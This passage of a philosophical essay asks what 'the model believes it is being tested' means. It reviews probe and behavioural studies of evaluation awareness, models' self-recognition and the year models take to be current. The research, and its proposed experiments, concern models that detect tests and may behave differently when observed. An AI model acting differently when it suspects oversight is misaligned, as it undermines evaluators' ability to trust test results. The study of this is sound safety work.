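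The past tense may work better than Biro allows. If "was" refers to the time of the call, then our sentence and the friend's are about the same man, place and time, just as Maria's "I" and Otto's "that woman" refer to the same person. In Biro's harder example, Pliny says "Vesuvius will erupt" three days before the traditional date of the eruption. We report that he said it *would* erupt, and Biro thinks that "Vesuvius would erupt" can't stand alone as a statement. But a historian could write, "The streets were busy that morning. Within days, Vesuvius would erupt." Tense seems to need a time from the context, much as "I" needs a speaker, which complicates Davidson's view but doesn't refute it.

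When a researcher writes that a model "believed it was being tested", she uses "it" and "was" to refer to the model and the time from her own point of view. Her readers can't tell from the report whether the model represented anything corresponding to "I" or "now".

### Three readings of "it believes it is being tested"

Suppose a company assesses job applicants by having each of them calm down an angry customer, played by a language model. The conversation is a test, but it is a test of the applicant. This case helps to separate three things that "The model believes it is being tested" might mean:

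- **A de se belief**, which the model could express as "I am being tested." In the applicant's test this would be false.
- **A belief about the conversation**, such as "This conversation is a test." In the applicant's test this would be true.
- **A classification of the text** as similar to the text of tests, which is what Šekrst and Geld suspected the decoders were detecting.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the style and source of prompts separately to find out whether a probe detects more than the style of the text. She used four groups of prompts: benchmark questions, messages from real users, lines from a test of conversational reasoning, and users' messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. She trained two kinds of probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The standard kind learned to separate benchmark questions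 from users' messages, and the paired kind learned from all four groups. The table gives the share of each group that the probes classified as tests.

| | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Users' messages | Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| Paired probe | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe evidently detected the layout of a benchmark question, since rewriting users' messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout barely affected its output. The paired probe shows that the activations also contain information about where a prompt came from. However, all the conversational test items came from one collection, so this probe may have learned to recognise that collection.

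Both probes have a more basic problem as evidence of a de se belief. Devbunova gave the model every one of these prompts as part of an experiment, so the model was being studied throughout. The labels "evaluation" and "deployment" describe where the text came from. If the model had worked out its real situation and represented "I am being tested" in response to every prompt, the probes would not have detected this, because a representation present in both groups does not help separate them.

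Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues gave 37 models with public weights two tasks that come closer to separating the readings (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, 2026). In the first, models judged whether a conversation transcript came from a test, and a model could do this well by recognising tests of *other* assistants. In the second, models answered questions about whether they themselves were currently under their developers' oversight.

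The best model scored 0.714 on the transcripts, compared with 0.819 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Several models' scores were due to layout. On Devbunova's four groups of prompts, for instance, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Neutral rewording of the questions about the models' own situation also made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate. Only one of the 15 correlations between the study's measures was significant, and it linked judging transcripts to how models respond when a prompt describes a harmful request as hypothetical, real or graded. So there is little reason to assume that a model that can detect a test in someone else's transcript can also detect when it is being tested itself. But these models had at most 32 billion weights, and the most capable current models may do better at both tasks.

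Nayan and colleagues also found a reason to be careful about inferring beliefs from behavior. Telling models that a grader would assess their response reduced how often they complied with harmful requests, from 18.0% to 13.2% on average. Telling them instead that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. If the first drop came from a belief that they were being tested, one would expect the second statement to have the opposite effect. The models may just have become more cautious whenever a prompt stressed that the request was serious.

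Heidari and colleagues built their probe from sentences addressed to the model. They compared activations for 16 pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator." This is closer to a de se belief than a contrast between benchmarks and chat, because "you" refers to the model. But one sentence also contains the word "user" and the other "evaluator." A useful control would be to build a second probe from sentences about somebody else, such as "Maria is talking to an AI evaluator." If the two probes gave the same readings, we would have no reason to think either detected a belief the model had about itself.

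Experimenters could also adapt the case of the numbered conversation. They would tell a model that even-numbered conversations are tests, give it an ordinary task, and then reveal the conversation's number. Only a digit would differ between the test and the real conversation, so a change in the model's activations and behavior could not come from the style of the text. Such a change would be good evidence of a belief about the conversation. To look for a de se belief, they could tell the model in half of the cases that the tests assess the assistant, and in the other half that they assess the user. A model with a de se belief should become more careful about its own behavior mainly when the tests assess the assistant.

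### Who or what has the belief

Whether these reports are true also depends on what "it" refers to. Suppose experimenters instruct a model to play Alex, an office assistant who doesn't know that he and his company are fictional. By noon, the model's activations and choices suggest that it takes the scene to be a test. In another conversation at the same time, the same model is helping a real user with her taxes, and nothing there suggests a test. At one o'clock, the system switches Alex's conversation to a different model, which reads it from the start and takes it at face value. The table shows whether "It believes it is being tested" is true.

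| What "it" refers to | At noon | At two o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| The first model's weights | No, since the same weights show no such belief in the tax conversation | No |
| The instance of the first model playing Alex | Yes | No, since it is no longer running |
| The conversation thread | Yes | No, since it has changed its mind |
| Alex | No | No |

If the believer is the thread, it stopped believing that it was being tested. But if each instance is a separate believer, none of them changed its beliefs, because one stopped running and another with different beliefs took over.

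What "I" refers to also affects whether the belief is true. Researchers are probably testing any popular model somewhere at any given moment. If "I" referred to the weights, the belief "I am being tested" would be true even in the instance helping a real user with her real tax return.

Chalmers, who prefers the thread, describes it as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, distinct from both the abstract model and the hardware running it. This fits what users usually expect, since someone who returns to a conversation a week later expects the same interlocutor and doesn't care which machine runs it. Congdon complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these interactions and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like. If a thread had experiences, they might give us another reason to count it as one subject or as several. But we can't observe whether a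 thread has any, so this is not much help in deciding what a belief report refers to.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, studied what models treat as their own. Chat models read conversations with markers that show whether each message came from the user, the assistant or the system prompt. Li and colleagues marked the same text in each of these three ways and compared the activations. In 13 of 25 models with public weights, the activations for the assistant version differed more from the other two than those two differed from each other. They compare this to how a cricket suppresses its response to its own chirps.

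Seven of the 13 models with the internal difference could also recognise their own messages, but none of the 12 without it could. When asked who had written a message, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" (meaning the assistant) with a probability of 0.77 if the message was marked as its own, and at most 0.07 otherwise. The researchers then edited the activations of six models along only the eight directions in each layer that best separated the model's own messages from a user's. When they replaced the values for the model's own message with those for a user's message, the model stopped claiming to have written it.

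They also had models play a guessing game that resembles Perry's situation in the supermarket. A message says that whoever wrote it has chosen the secret number. If the model wrote the message, it should say "Go ahead", and if the user wrote it, the model should guess. To play correctly, the model has to know that the writer chose the number and whether it is the writer itself. The same kind of edit changed which role models took, though nobody asked them who wrote the message. For each version of the game that the models could play correctly, at least one edit changed their role as expected, and none changed it in the wrong direction.

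These models therefore have an internal state that functions partly like a belief such as "I wrote that." Its subject seems to be the assistant in one conversation. The texts in the experiment did not have to come from the model being studied, so the state depends on the marker, not the true author. If a user pasted in text the same model had written in another conversation, the marker would label it as the user's. This suggests that if these models have de se beliefs, the "I" in those beliefs is closer to Chalmers's thread than to the weights.

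### The assistant's point of view

Before developers train a model to act as an assistant, they train it to predict text of all kinds. The result, called a base model, can continue a user's message as readily as an assistant's reply, so there is no obvious reason for it to treat either side of a conversation as its own.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that further training of a base model changes the words it is poised to say as it reads. The researchers applied the Jacobian lens, which lists these words, to a finished Claude model and its base version. In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that all their pain is gone. While the finished model was still reading this sentence, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safe". For the base model,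 it showed words like "pain" and "feels" at both doses.

The base model could produce a similar reply, but words connected with the reply tended to appear in its lens readouts only once the assistant's turn had begun. In the finished model, they often appeared during the user's message. The same difference occurred with words such as "sorry" and "grief" when users mentioned a bereavement in passing. The researchers describe this as the lens readouts acquiring the assistant's point of view. They found no sign that the base model favoured any particular one.

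Heidari and colleagues found, using a probe for evaluation awareness, that base versions of the Olmo 3 models already separated test questions from real users' messages. If a base model doesn't treat either side of the conversation as its own, this separation is probably a classification of the text and can hardly be a belief that the model itself is being tested. The direction that the probe measured changed considerably during the first stage of assistant training and stayed almost the same through the later stages. The classification may have become connected with the assistant's situation during that first stage, but the direction might also have changed for some other reason.

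When the finished model was about to speak as someone other than Claude, such as a demon or a poet, the lens often showed the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" at the start of its turn. These words did not appear when it was speaking as Claude, or in the base model. So the finished model seems to have kept track of when it was playing a part, and we should be reluctant to credit it with Alex's beliefs merely because it speaks for him.

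The researchers also wrote the beginning of some answers for the model, making it choose an option it had earlier rejected, such as cheaper food over animal welfare. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases. It may have believed, without saying so, that this was not its own view, although a single "BUT" doesn't express a whole proposition.

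In another experiment, researchers asked the model not to think about something while copying a sentence. The forbidden idea almost always appeared in the lens anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model. This could be a de se belief about the present moment, such as "I am failing at this." The researchers offer this interpretation tentatively, because the instruction alone might have produced the word even if the model hadn't registered its failure.

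### What year a model takes it to be

The word "now" is difficult for models because their training data end at some date, but people keep using the models for months or years afterward. The word also refers to different times in different training documents. A model can learn that "now" refers to the time of writing and still have no way to determine what time that is in a new conversation.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's view of the present in two ways. The first was to ask, using ten different prompts, what year it was. The second used verbs. They gave models the words "In 1960 there", then "In 1961 there", and so on, and recorded how likely the next word was to be in the past tense ("was" or "were") or in the present or future ("is", "are" or "will"). The year implied by a model's verbs is

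the first year *y* for which P(past | *y*) < P(present or future | *y*).

For example, after "In 2022 there", a model might give past verbs a probability of 0.55 and present and future verbs 0.40. After "In 2023 there", those probabilities might be 0.38 and 0.57. The model treats 2022 as past and 2023 as present or future, so its verbs imply that the current year is 2023.

Across 13 base models, the year a model treated as the present was on average within about ten months of the end of its training data. Asking base models for the year directly worked badly. One small model's answers averaged 2011 and varied widely from prompt to prompt. After the first stage of assistant training, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts. As with the assistant's point of view, a stable answer about the present appeared only once the model had a particular speaker to answer as.

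In finished models, the year the model stated and the year implied by its verbs were both usually close to the end of the data used in later training. When van Adrichem and colleagues named another year in the instructions, the stated year matched it in 94.6% of 351 cases, but the year implied by the verbs matched in only 1.7%. Editing the weights could move the implied year to within six years of the target, but then the stated year hardly changed.

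A model might tell a user that it is 2035 and still predict "will" as the next word after "In 2030 there". On a dispositional view of belief, we should ask which year the model relies on for other purposes, such as working out someone's age or whether an election has happened. The choice of "will" might reflect a habit, like writing last year's date on a form in January, which doesn't show that the writer is confused about the year.

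The internal evidence also suggests that the verb tenses don't depend on a stored belief such as "It is now 2023." In one model, a single direction in the activations for a year affected which tense came next. Activations taken from four-digit numbers that were not dates had much the same effect in the early layers. This looks like a learned association between numbers and tenses. If the model believes that it is 2023 because of these associations, the belief is tacit.

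A model that knows about its own position could do better than either measure. It could reason that its training data seem to end in 2023, that companies usually release models some months later, and that people then use them for a year or more, so it is probably 2024 or 2025. This conclusion is a de se belief because it concerns when *this* conversation is taking place. A model that wrongly believes it is still 2023 may conclude that a real news story from 2025 is invented, and that the conversation is therefore a test.

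### The case against a special kind of belief

Some philosophers think Perry and Lewis overstated the importance of indexicals. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that "I" plays no special part in explaining what people do, and Ofra Magidor reached a similar conclusion about de se attitudes in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015).

One of their arguments is that the supermarket story is an ordinary case of not knowing that two descriptions fit the same thing. A fan who wants Judy Garland's autograph may walk past a woman he knows as Frances Gumm because he doesn't know that she is Judy Garland. Nobody concludes from this that beliefs about Judy Garland are of a special kind. Similarly, Perry didn't know that he was the shopper with the torn sack.

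Defenders of de se belief reply that whatever name or description we give Perry for the shopper, he still has to know that it applies to *him* before he will stop. Cappelen and Dever answer that we can explain action without this extra belief. If someone believes that Perry's sack is leaking and wants Perry to fix it, what he does depends on what he is able to do. Perry can fix the sack himself, while another shopper can only tell him about it. This seems incomplete as an account of Perry, because in the supermarket he already wanted the shopper with the torn sack to stop, and was able to stop, but kept walking. We still have to say that he didn't know that *his* stopping would solve the problem.

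The sceptics' case is stronger for language models. A chat model acts by producing the assistant's side of a conversation. In the guessing game, it could play correctly by representing that the assistant chose the number and then writing what such an assistant would say. A base model could use the same information to write both sides, producing "Go ahead" for the assistant and a guess for the user. It would also need to track whose turn it was writing. Defenders would call this a simple belief about where it is in the conversation, while sceptics could say it is only part of how the system produces text.

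If the sceptics are right, researchers can say that a model believes it is being tested without first showing that it has a concept of itself. It is enough for the model to believe that the assistant in the conversation is being tested, and for this belief to affect what it writes as the assistant. Researchers would still have to rule out that the model is only responding to the style of the text, or that it believes somebody else is being tested. A model that had read that conversation 5,211 was a test would also still have to find out which conversation it was in.
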